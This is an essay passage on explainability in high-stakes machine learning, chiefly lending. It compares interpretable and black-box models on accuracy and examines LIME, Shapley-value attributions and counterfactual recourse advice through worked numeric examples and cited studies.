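*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) makes the best-known case for using such models. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be right in every case. If it were, the lender could use the explanation as its model instead. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which. Developers accept this because they assume that complex models are more accurate. Rudin disputes that assumption for data with meaningful features, such as income or past convictions. If she is right, developers who use black boxes on such data risk giving false explanations without gaining accuracy.

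*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also doubts that a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. It traces the habit of using them to the field's origins in tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where one mistake does little harm, and says that most developers never try to build an interpretable model. In one of its examples, Google replaced the official US air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. People deciding whether it was safe to go outside could not check how the model arrived at its figures.

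The first part of Rudin's argument has the same weakness as Douglas's case against post-hoc explanations, because an explanation that is wrong in other cases can still be right about a particular refusal. Much therefore depends on whether readable models predict as well as black boxes. If they do, even a small risk of a wrong explanation is not worth taking.

### What readability costs in accuracy

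*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful comparisons. It tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, the only ones out of 1,053 from earlier benchmarks that represented realistic prediction tasks. It ranked the models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The rating of a random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, is fixed at 1000. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about ten times out of eleven.

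When tuned and averaged over several versions, the EBM reached a rating of 1292. The neural network RealMLP had 1569, the boosted-tree programs LightGBM and CatBoost had 1532 and 1489, and plain linear models had 919. At these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four datasets out of five, and the EBM should beat a linear model on about nine out of ten.

Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin, but for credit the margins are more informative. The table shows each model's AUC on three of the benchmark's loan datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

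| Model | Give Me Some Credit (150,000 borrowers) | Taiwanese credit cards (30,000) | German Credit (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.780 |
| EBM | 0.865 | 0.784 | 0.787 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.867 | 0.785 | 0.795 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.867 | 0.785 | 0.796 |
| TabM (neural network) | 0.867 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

On the two larger datasets, the EBM achieves about nine-tenths of the improvement that the best model in the table makes over logistic regression. On German Credit it achieves less than half, but results there vary by about 0.02 from one test split to the next, so the difference may be due to chance.

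The EBM did much worse on some other datasets in the benchmark. Its typical error was 18% higher than CatBoost's in predicting diamond prices and 45% higher in predicting aerofoil noise. One of its larger losses involved decisions about people. On records of Amazon employees' requests for access to company resources, its AUC was 0.842, compared with 0.883 for CatBoost.

Newer work makes additive models look somewhat better. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one from splines, with a term for every pair of features, and ran it without tuning on 300 datasets. It came 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They also tested models on cases unlike their training data, which a lender might see in a recession, by cutting a region out of each dataset, training on the rest and testing on the missing part. The additive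 model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets they compared. But two datasets accounted for more than half of the average advantage, and all 22 involved predicting quantities such as house prices, not categories such as whether a borrower defaults.

The strongest competitors are now tabular foundation models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train such a model once, usually on a huge number of artificial tables. A lender then gives it the new applicant's data and a table of past borrowers with their outcomes, and gets a prediction without further training. By September 2026 these models led the TabArena rankings. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place for one of its own versions and a score of 1394 for CatBoost. Cheng and colleagues' model scored 1676 but ranked only 11th of 99.

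In credit, the lead is smaller. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had an average AUC of 0.764, CatBoost 0.750 and logistic regression 0.715. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost was larger when data were scarce (0.700 to 0.677 with 750 borrowers). But it underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, so a lender that uses a fixed probability cutoff would have to correct its output first. It is also further from a readable formula than boosted trees are, because each prediction depends on the past borrowers in the table as well as on the applicant.

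Baesens and colleagues did not include an EBM. Since EBMs came within 0.002 of CatBoost's AUC on the two larger loan datasets in TabArena, a lender using an EBM would probably have an AUC about 0.015 lower than with the best foundation model. Out of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a good borrower, it would rank about 15 more in the wrong order. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different datasets and test procedures.

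Rudin's claim that readable models are no less accurate is therefore slightly too strong for credit and clearly wrong for some other data. Her practical advice is sounder. A lender can fit an EBM and a black box to its own records within days and measure the difference in accuracy. If the difference is 0.002, the lender has little excuse for choosing the model it can't read.

### When the formula is readable but the reasons are not

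The contributions in an additive model are always the ones that produced the score, but the reasons a lender draws from them can still be arbitrary or meaningless, often because features are correlated. Suppose a credit file contains two fields that always agree, "late payment in the last year" and "account recently past due", and that a late payment lowers an applicant's score by 0.8 in log odds. The training procedure can assign the whole 0.8 reduction to one field, assign 0.4 to each, or have one field lower the score by 1.2 and the other raise it by 0.4. Every version gives every applicant the same score. But if utilization lowers an applicant's score by 0.5, it will be her second reason under the first version and her main reason under the second. Real features rarely match perfectly, but the more closely they match, the more the split depends on chance. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*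 (2025) notes more generally that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns, so a lender that retrains its model may change people's reasons without changing many decisions.

Grouping related features helps. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, credit limit and utilization as one block, since utilization is the balance divided by the limit. The lender can add up the contributions within the block and report one reason, whose size no longer depends on how training divided the effect among the three features.

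Features that mean nothing to a person are harder to deal with. Developers often combine raw data into new features before training a model. One dataset in Baesens and colleagues' study had 2,986 variables, which they compressed into at most 99 principal components, each a weighted mixture of the original variables. Logistic regression on such components is still a simple sum, but "component 41 was too low" is no use to an applicant, who couldn't check the figure or change it. The same is true of a risk index that a lender buys from a data company. Rudin's argument applies only if people can understand the inputs as well as the formula.

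A model can also have too many terms. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* considers additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, and Dimitriadis and colleagues' model uses all of them. In the scorecard example, four reasons accounted for the entire gap of 60 points. If the same gap were spread over 40 features that each took off between one and two points, the four largest would explain at most eight points. A letter listing those four would be accurate but would omit most of what led to the refusal. Developers can limit the number of terms, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

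For the passenger and the factory worker, there may be no readable features to start from. A single high-definition camera image has about two million pixels, and the brightness of any one pixel doesn't show whether a pedestrian is in the road. If she takes one step to the left, she appears in different pixels. A curve for each pixel would therefore be useless to read and very poor at prediction, and the same is true of individual readings from a robot's force or vibration sensors. Rudin does include computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes. A carmaker can have a neural network turn the image into a few statements, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", and let a short rule list decide whether to brake. If the network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the passenger can learn which rule applied but not why the network made the mistake.

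## Explanations computed after the decision: LIME and Shapley values

A lender that scores applicants with boosted trees or a neural network has no table of points from which to read reasons, so it has to compute the reasons afterwards. The best-known methods for this are LIME and a family based on the Shapley value. Both produce an attribution, a number for each feature that represents its contribution to the score.

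To see how they work, suppose a lender computes a risk score as a + 2b + 3ab, where a is 1 if the applicant recently missed a payment, b is 1 if her credit utilization is high, and each is otherwise 0. A missed payment alone gives a score of 1, and high utilization alone gives 2. An applicant with both scores 6, because the last term adds 3 only when they occur together. The lender has to decide how much of the 6 to attribute to each factor.

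### A straight line near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the fact that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple linear one close to a single case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record, each with some features switched off.
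2. Run the lender's model on every copy and note the score.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted copies and use its coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a list with a one for each feature left on and a zero for each switched off. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features, choose the most useful ones with a standard selection method, and then fit the coefficients. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction took less than three seconds on a laptop for a 1,000-tree model and about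 ten minutes for an image network.

The tiny model has only four possible copies, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 6. If each switched-off feature divides a copy's weight by four, the best-fitting line gives the missed payment a coefficient of 3.4 and utilization 4.4. If all four copies have equal weight, the coefficients are 2.5 and 3.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks, they approach 4 and 5. The applicant and the model are the same in each case, so the coefficients differ only because of σ, which the developer chooses.

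Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the original model curves sharply even near the applicant. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result with the explanation. LIME can also reveal mistakes that are not apparent from a model's accuracy. One of their classifiers distinguished newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism.

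### Dividing six points of risk

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the score is the payoff. The lender starts from a reference case, here an applicant with neither problem and a score of 0. It then switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time and records how much each switch adds to the score. Since these amounts depend on the order of the switches, the lender averages each feature's amount over all possible orders.

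| Order | Added by missed payment (a) | Added by utilization (b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payment first | 1 | 5 |
| Utilization first | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The averages add up to 6, the whole difference from the reference. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

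Shapley's rule is the only one with four desirable properties: the shares add up to the total, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, players with identical effects get equal shares, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the separate games. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on this result in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, now the usual name for Shapley values applied to models. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. In a points scorecard, the features don't interact, so each feature's Shapley value is its shortfall against the reference.

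Utilization's Shapley value of 3.5 is an average that includes its effect for someone with no missed payment. This applicant has missed a payment, so if she reduced her utilization and nothing else changed, her score would fall by 5, from 6 to 1. It is easy to misread the Shapley value as a forecast of that change.

### Compared with whom?

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that Shapley's proof applies once someone has defined the game. Developers define it in different ways, get very different attributions, and can cite the same proof for all of them. One choice they make in defining the game is the reference. The next table shows the attributions for the same score of 6 against four references.

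| Reference | Its score | Missed payment | Utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| High utilization only | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Half with neither problem, half with high utilization only | 1 on average | 3.25 | 1.75 |

Utilization is the leading reason when the applicant is compared with a spotless one, but the missed payment becomes the leading reason when half of the comparison group also has high utilization. The values in every row are arithmetically correct and add up to the gap they explain.

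In simulated credit data, the leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants when Sudjianto and Burakov switched from their broad comparison group to the narrowly approved people whom the model treated most like the applicant. For the applicant with a serious delinquency and 53% utilization, the total gap in log odds hardly moved, from 1.76 to 1.75, but delinquency's share fell from 1.87 to 0.61, while the share of revolving credit (balance, limit and utilization together) rose from −0.07 to 1.14. A share can exceed the total because other features count in the applicant's favour.

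### Filling in what is missing

The developer also has to decide how to replace the values of features left out of a calculation. Independent replacement takes them from reference records without regard to the values that are kept. Conditional replacement takes them only from people who resemble the applicant in the features that are kept.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a model that recommends movers for hiring and uses only whether they are men. In the invented data, 90% of applicants are men and every good lifter is a man. The model gives a man who lifts well a score of 1, compared with an average of 0.9. Independent replacement attributes the whole 0.1 difference to his sex. Conditional replacement attributes 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, because anyone who lifts well in this data must be a man. An auditor who saw the second result might conclude that the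 model used lifting ability.

Independent replacement creates hybrid records that no real person could have, such as a $3,400 balance on a $10,000 limit with 85% utilization. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output for them may mean little. A dishonest developer can also exploit the difference between hybrids and real files to hide what a model does. Swapping related features together helps. When Sudjianto and Burakov did this, their model's error on the hybrids was about the same as on real refused applicants, although they used simulated, well-behaved data.

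Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply to critics that both kinds of replacement are legitimate but serve different purposes. Conditional replacement suits a biologist looking for genes that influence a disease, because it spreads credit across related genes, whichever of them the model picked. A refused borrower wants to know what this particular model did, so independent replacement is the better choice. Chen and colleagues tested the lending case on loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent replacement. US lenders also have a legal reason to prefer it, because conditional replacement can credit a factor that the model never scored, and Regulation B does not allow a lender to name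 such a factor as a reason.

When a lender averages over many references, the top-ranked feature can also depend on whether the model's output is measured as a probability or in log odds. A drop in log odds from 0 to −1 lowers a default probability from 50% to 27%, but a drop from −4 to −5 lowers it only from 1.8% to 0.7%. Both drops count equally on the log-odds scale, while comparisons in the middle range dominate the average on the probability scale.

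### Exact for trees, sampled for the rest

A full Shapley calculation requires the model's output for every combination of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Sudjianto and Burakov needed 64 runs per reference for six groups of features, while twenty separate features would require more than a million runs per reference.

A computer can calculate Shapley values for a tree model without trying every combination of features, because each endpoint of a tree has a fixed value. For a given applicant and reference, it works out which answers a hybrid must take from each to reach a particular endpoint. A short formula then divides the endpoint's value among those features. A boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, so each feature's shares are added up across the trees too.

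The standard program for this is TreeSHAP. Its results are exact only for one way of filling in missing features, and *Explanation Shift* (2023) stresses the difference between the theoretical Shapley values and the various implementations. Sundararajan and Najmi found the assumptions of an early tree method so unclear that they had to ask Lundberg, who replied that the method takes the distribution of features from the tree itself. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, a lender generally can't get the value for revolving credit by adding TreeSHAP's figures for balance, limit and utilization. The lender has to swap the three features together from the start.

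For other models, developers average the results over a random sample of orders and references, so the explanation differs from run to run. Even when the calculation for each reference is exact, a small sample of references can mislead. Merrick and Taly explained a bike-rental model's prediction of 210 rentals in one hour by comparing it with 100 randomly drawn reference hours. The time of day received −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15, so its sign was uncertain. Using the full test data as references narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. This small average was also misleading, because the time of day mattered most in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, but its positive and negative contributions cancelled out.

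### When retraining changes the reasons

More computation removes sampling noise but not the differences between trained models. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, using the same settings but a different random seed each time. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 features in each model by their total SHAP contribution across all customers.

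The top and bottom of the ranking were stable. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Third place varied more, going to the September bill in 56 models and the September payment in 29. In the middle, an indicator that the customer had used revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Overall agreement between the rankings was still 0.98, where 1 means they are identical, so a lender that checked only this figure would miss the instability in the middle. Lin and Wang advise against relying on unstable features in notices to customers. But they ranked features over the whole portfolio, so we can't tell from their ranking how often an individual's main reasons would change.

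Correlated features make some of this unavoidable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when two features are interchangeable, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and still put one feature ahead of the other. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example of a credit model, income and the debt-to-income ratio are closely related, so each can rank first in about half of the retrained versions. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the features can't be separated.

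Averaging makes the reasons more stable but not necessarily more faithful. If the lender used version 14 of a model to refuse the applicant, it has to explain version 14, and an average over 25 versions describes a model that was not used for the decision. If the lender also bases its decisions on the average of the 25 scores, the averaged attributions are exact for the decision, because the Shapley values of a sum of models equal the sum of each model's Shapley values.

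### Six methods, one defendant

Two methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had often seen this happen. One described a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one method's explanation and against it in another's.

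Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, and more still on news articles. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a correlation of 0.90), but two of the gradient methods showed almost no agreement about individual pixels (0.001).

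Much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients and a smoothed version called SmoothGrad both measure the slope at the applicant's own position, and they agreed with each other consistently. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the slope by the feature's value, also agreed consistently with Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes on the way from a reference to the applicant. In the $12,000 car loan example, it is correct both that the slope at the applicant's income of $52,000 is zero, because the curve is flat there, and that her income counts in her favour compared with a reference applicant who earns $30,000.

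People choose between these methods without asking which one fits their purpose. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses about how they resolve such conflicts, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could reduce confusion, but two methods that agree can both be wrong for the question at hand.

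### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) presents the strongest mathematical objection. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the reference. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

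The theorem concerns what a reader can infer from an attribution about the effect of small changes to a feature. For example, two models that use only utilization might both give a risk score of 6 at 85% and 2 at a reference of 30%. A complete method must attribute the 4-point difference to utilization in both. But in the first model risk rises steadily from 80% to 90%, while in the second it peaks at 80% and then falls. An applicant who cuts her utilization from 85% to 80% lowers her risk score under the first model and raises it under the second, and she can't tell from the attribution which model scored her.

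Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is with ordinary neural networks, two models can behave in any two different ways near the applicant and still have the same attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves far from the applicant, near the reference, and that can offset any local behaviour. A test that uses only the attribution to distinguish between two local behaviours therefore cannot be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

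*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also shows with examples that a feature can matter and still receive a Shapley value of zero. If the risk score were a + 2b − 2ab, the missed payment would add 1 when it came first and subtract 1 when it came second, for a Shapley value of 0. Yet without the missed payment, this applicant's score would be 2 instead of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew the wrong inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome.

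The theorem is a worst-case result, so the researchers also tested real networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved each feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had shown which direction was better and which features the model was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

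Attributions are still reliable for linear models, which may explain why Chen and colleagues' ranking worked so well with logistic regression. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. If a lender has constrained its model so that higher utilization can never lower the risk, the direction of the effect is known in advance, but not how much a small change would help. Anyone with access to the model can also change the feature and run the model again. In one calculation by Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect whether a model was sensitive to a group of ten features, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms. The theorem also doesn't make the attribution itself wrong. In the example, utilization does account for the 4 points between the applicant and the reference.

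### The case for a declared reference

The main defence of Shapley values rests on this last point. Merrick and Taly argue that an attribution answers a contrastive question, "why this rather than that?", and that the reference is the "that". For example, a student who gets a B+ wants to know how her essay differed from those that got an A−, not from every essay in the pile. On this view, dependence on the reference is not a defect as long as someone chooses the reference deliberately and says what it is.

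They tried this on a model of LendingClub loans that gave a high-income applicant a 28% risk of default. Compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 14%, recently opened accounts contributed 10 percentage points, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing. Compared with accepted applicants, whose average risk was 5%, recently opened accounts contributed 11 points and the other three factors contributed 2, 2 and 3. The second comparison suits a refused applicant better, because she has no reason to care how she differs from other people who were refused.

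Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, accept that every attribution method makes assumptions and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A lender that already stores its reference in the decision record could add the treatment of missing features, the scale and the number of samples. An auditor could then reproduce the figures, apart from sampling noise.

This answers the charge that the numbers are arbitrary, as long as the lender makes these choices in advance. It helps the applicant less, since she doesn't choose the reference and will probably read "credit utilization" as advice to lower it. The numbers don't show whether a lower figure would have got her the loan. The lender can find that out only by running the model with that figure.

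## Explanations that say what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation gives feature values that would have changed the model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed offering one for any automated decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. She could act on this without learning how the model works.

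### Searching for the nearest approval

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the trained model fixed and search for an altered version of the applicant, x′, that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real record, x′ is the altered record, f is the model and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term penalises missing that score, d measures the distance between the two records, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, the computer solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′.

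Suppose a lender computes a score as 50 + 2 × income (in thousands of dollars) − utilization (in percent), with a pass mark of 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and a utilization of 50 scores 80. If d is the sum of the squared changes, the search reaches a score of 96.7 with λ = 1 and 99.6 with λ = 10. As λ grows, the score approaches 100, income approaches 48, and utilization approaches 46.

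But she could also pass by earning 10 more, by cutting her utilization by 20 points, or by any combination in which twice the income rise plus the cut in utilization equals 20. The model provides no basis for choosing among these options, so the explanation she receives depends on how distance is measured.

As a starting point, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the median. Dividing by it puts dollars and percentages on a common scale. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared changes tends to confine the change to a few features, which shortens the letter.

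| Distance | Closest passing applicant |
| --- | --- |
| Squared changes, unscaled | Income 48, utilization 46 |
| Absolute changes; MAD of 15 for income, 20 for utilization | Income 50, utilization 50 |
| Absolute changes; MAD of 8 for income, 25 for utilization | Income 40, utilization 30 |

Two lenders with the same formula but different customers could therefore give her different advice. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that such a scale is arbitrary from her point of view, because a wide spread of incomes among a lender's customers doesn't make it easier for one of them to earn more. They would rather measure the effort, time or money a change takes, but these differ from person to person and the lender doesn't know them.

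Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades and found that the choice of distance matters a lot. They looked for changes that would raise one student's poor prediction to average. With an unscaled squared distance, the answer was to raise his earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4 and his entrance exam score from 18.3 to 20.6. With the MAD distance, the answer was to raise only his exam score, to 34.9.

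They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, so that an applicant can pick the change that suits her. Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms will provide many, because enough counterfactuals would allow someone to reconstruct the model. The two in the example already show that $1,000 of income counts as much as two points of utilization, if the formula is a simple sum. A lender that sends only one may choose it in its own interest, for instance by telling her how to qualify for the loan with the most profitable interest rate.

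### A fact about the model is not yet advice

A true statement about the model is enough for someone whose file is wrong, like the applicant for the $12,000 car loan, because correcting the file changes nothing else in her life. Wachter and colleagues defend their method, which treats features as independent, partly because they consider independence a sensible model of errors in a file. They also think an accurate causal model would be extremely hard to build and explain to lay people.

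An applicant whose file is correct needs changes that she can make, which researchers call actionable recourse. The lender can start by preventing the search from altering features such as age. This makes the advice more practical but can hide what the decision depended on. For both Black students in the law school example, the counterfactual raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A search that couldn't alter race would have changed only the exam scores. A lender can run both searches, using the restricted one for advice and the unrestricted one to check its model. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant.

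The easiest change may also differ from the main reason for the refusal. Suppose narrowly approved applicants have an average income of 51 and an average utilization of 50, for a score of 102. The refused applicant scores 22 points lower, entirely because of her income, but she would still pass if she cut her utilization by 20 points. A US lender that told her only this could be leaving out a principal reason.

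Features also affect one another. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that uses income and length of employment. Suppose the score also includes two points for each year in the current job, the applicant has been in hers for six years, and the pass mark is 12 points higher, so she is still 20 short. The lender tells her to earn 10 more. If she does so by changing jobs, she gains 20 points, loses 12 and fails again. If she stays for another year, a raise of 9 is enough. The letter was correct about the model, but she had no way to raise her income without changing something else. The lender also didn't warn her that changing jobs would lower her score.

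Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that make such letters look more useful than they are. Three of them are that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action, that the training data can supply a common scale for all features, and that the advice won't conflict with the rest of a person's life. The third fails if, for example, a letter about a loan advises someone to stay in their job when they need a new one for its health insurance.

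The last assumption is that the model is stable, has only two outcomes, and that moving further in the recommended direction always helps. A model may score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would pass the range that scores higher. She may also be approved at an interest rate she would not accept.

### The model she comes back to

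By the time an applicant has followed the advice, the lender may have retrained its model. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often counterfactuals still work after the model changes. They computed counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets and then changed the networks in eight ways, such as training on a resampled dataset, starting from a different random seed or using another architecture. The table shows their results for HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit from the scoring company FICO. The size of the change is the average per feature, in units of the MAD.

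| Method | Still valid after the model changed | Size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest record that the model approves | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Advice from the original search worked only slightly more than half the time, although none of the eight kinds of change altered more than 5% of the models' predictions on average. This is probably because the closest counterfactual only just passes. The altered applicant in the scoring example has exactly 100 points, so a new model that scores her half a point lower will reject her.

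The robust methods look for a target with some margin. BetaRCE trains 32 versions of the model on resampled data and looks for a change that would produce the desired outcome in nearly all of them. RobX moves the target until inputs close to it get similar scores. On the HELOC dataset, RobX's balanced setting required a change more than twice as large as the original search did.

APΔS, which tests each counterfactual against small random shifts in the network's parameters, seems to avoid this drawback on HELOC. But on a breast cancer dataset, only 58.5% of its counterfactuals remained valid, and only 11% did when the network started from a new random seed. A lender would have to test it on its own models before relying on it. The benchmark left out boosted trees, which many lenders use. It also let the methods alter every feature, so advice limited to what applicants can actually change could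 require larger changes from them.

*ElliCE* (2026) uses an ellipsoid around the trained model to represent the set of models that fit the data almost equally well. It then computes a counterfactual that would still lead to the desired outcome under the least favourable model in that set. The guarantee does not extend to models outside the set.

A margin chosen in advance may not be enough if the lender continually updates its model. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, simulated streams of data in which the correct boundary between outcomes gradually moved, and found that even RobX's counterfactuals became invalid. They propose adjusting a counterfactual whenever the current model's confidence in it drops below 60%, which kept more than 99% of them valid at the end of the streams. However, an applicant could then receive a second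 letter with a new target when she has nearly reached the old one.

Advice can also fail because the applicant's circumstances change, even if the model stays the same. If her income falls by 5 while she cuts her utilization by 20 points, she scores 90. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) added trends such as fluctuating incomes to a loan dataset. Advice that ignored cause and effect worked for 92% of applicants at first and for 13% fifty time steps later. The paper's own method, which forecasts the trend, still worked for 72%, but results varied widely between runs. On data about reoffending, it underestimated the trend and ended up at 78%, compared with 87% for one of the methods that ignore time.

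These failure rates all come from simulations. Banks have records of people who were refused and applied again, but De Toni and colleagues note that banks rarely share these records, so outsiders can't tell how often real applicants follow such advice and are still refused.

### When many applicants follow the same advice

The advice can also change the model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens software engineers and has learned that good ones are often active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It tells rejected candidates to be more active there, and many install a tool that posts trivial updates every day. By the time the company retrains its model, GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, so the new model gives it no weight. A master's degree would still have counted, because studying for one makes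 people better engineers.

König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice. A standard counterfactual looks for the closest record with a better prediction. Causal recourse looks for the easiest action that would improve the prediction, taking into account its effects on other features. Improvement-focused recourse looks for the easiest action that would make the person actually qualified. In a simulation of college admissions based on real student data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed the first two kinds fell by nearly 80% after the researchers refitted the model. The rate did not change for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse. The simulation made symptoms of ability easier to alter than its causes, so the fall would probably be smaller where symptoms are not easier to alter.

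One recommendation is to advise people only to make changes that improve their real qualifications. Lenders seldom know enough about cause and effect to do this, and it rules out some of the easiest ways to get approved. Even this advice can fail after the model is retrained, as König and colleagues show with a constructed case.

When the number of loans or places is limited, applicants who improve enough to be accepted raise the pass mark for the rest. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studied this with fixed scoring models. Telling every rejected applicant who could reach the old pass mark to do so barely increased their acceptance rate compared with doing nothing. If 40% of applicants can be accepted, at most two-thirds of those first rejected can get in, even if they displace everyone accepted before.

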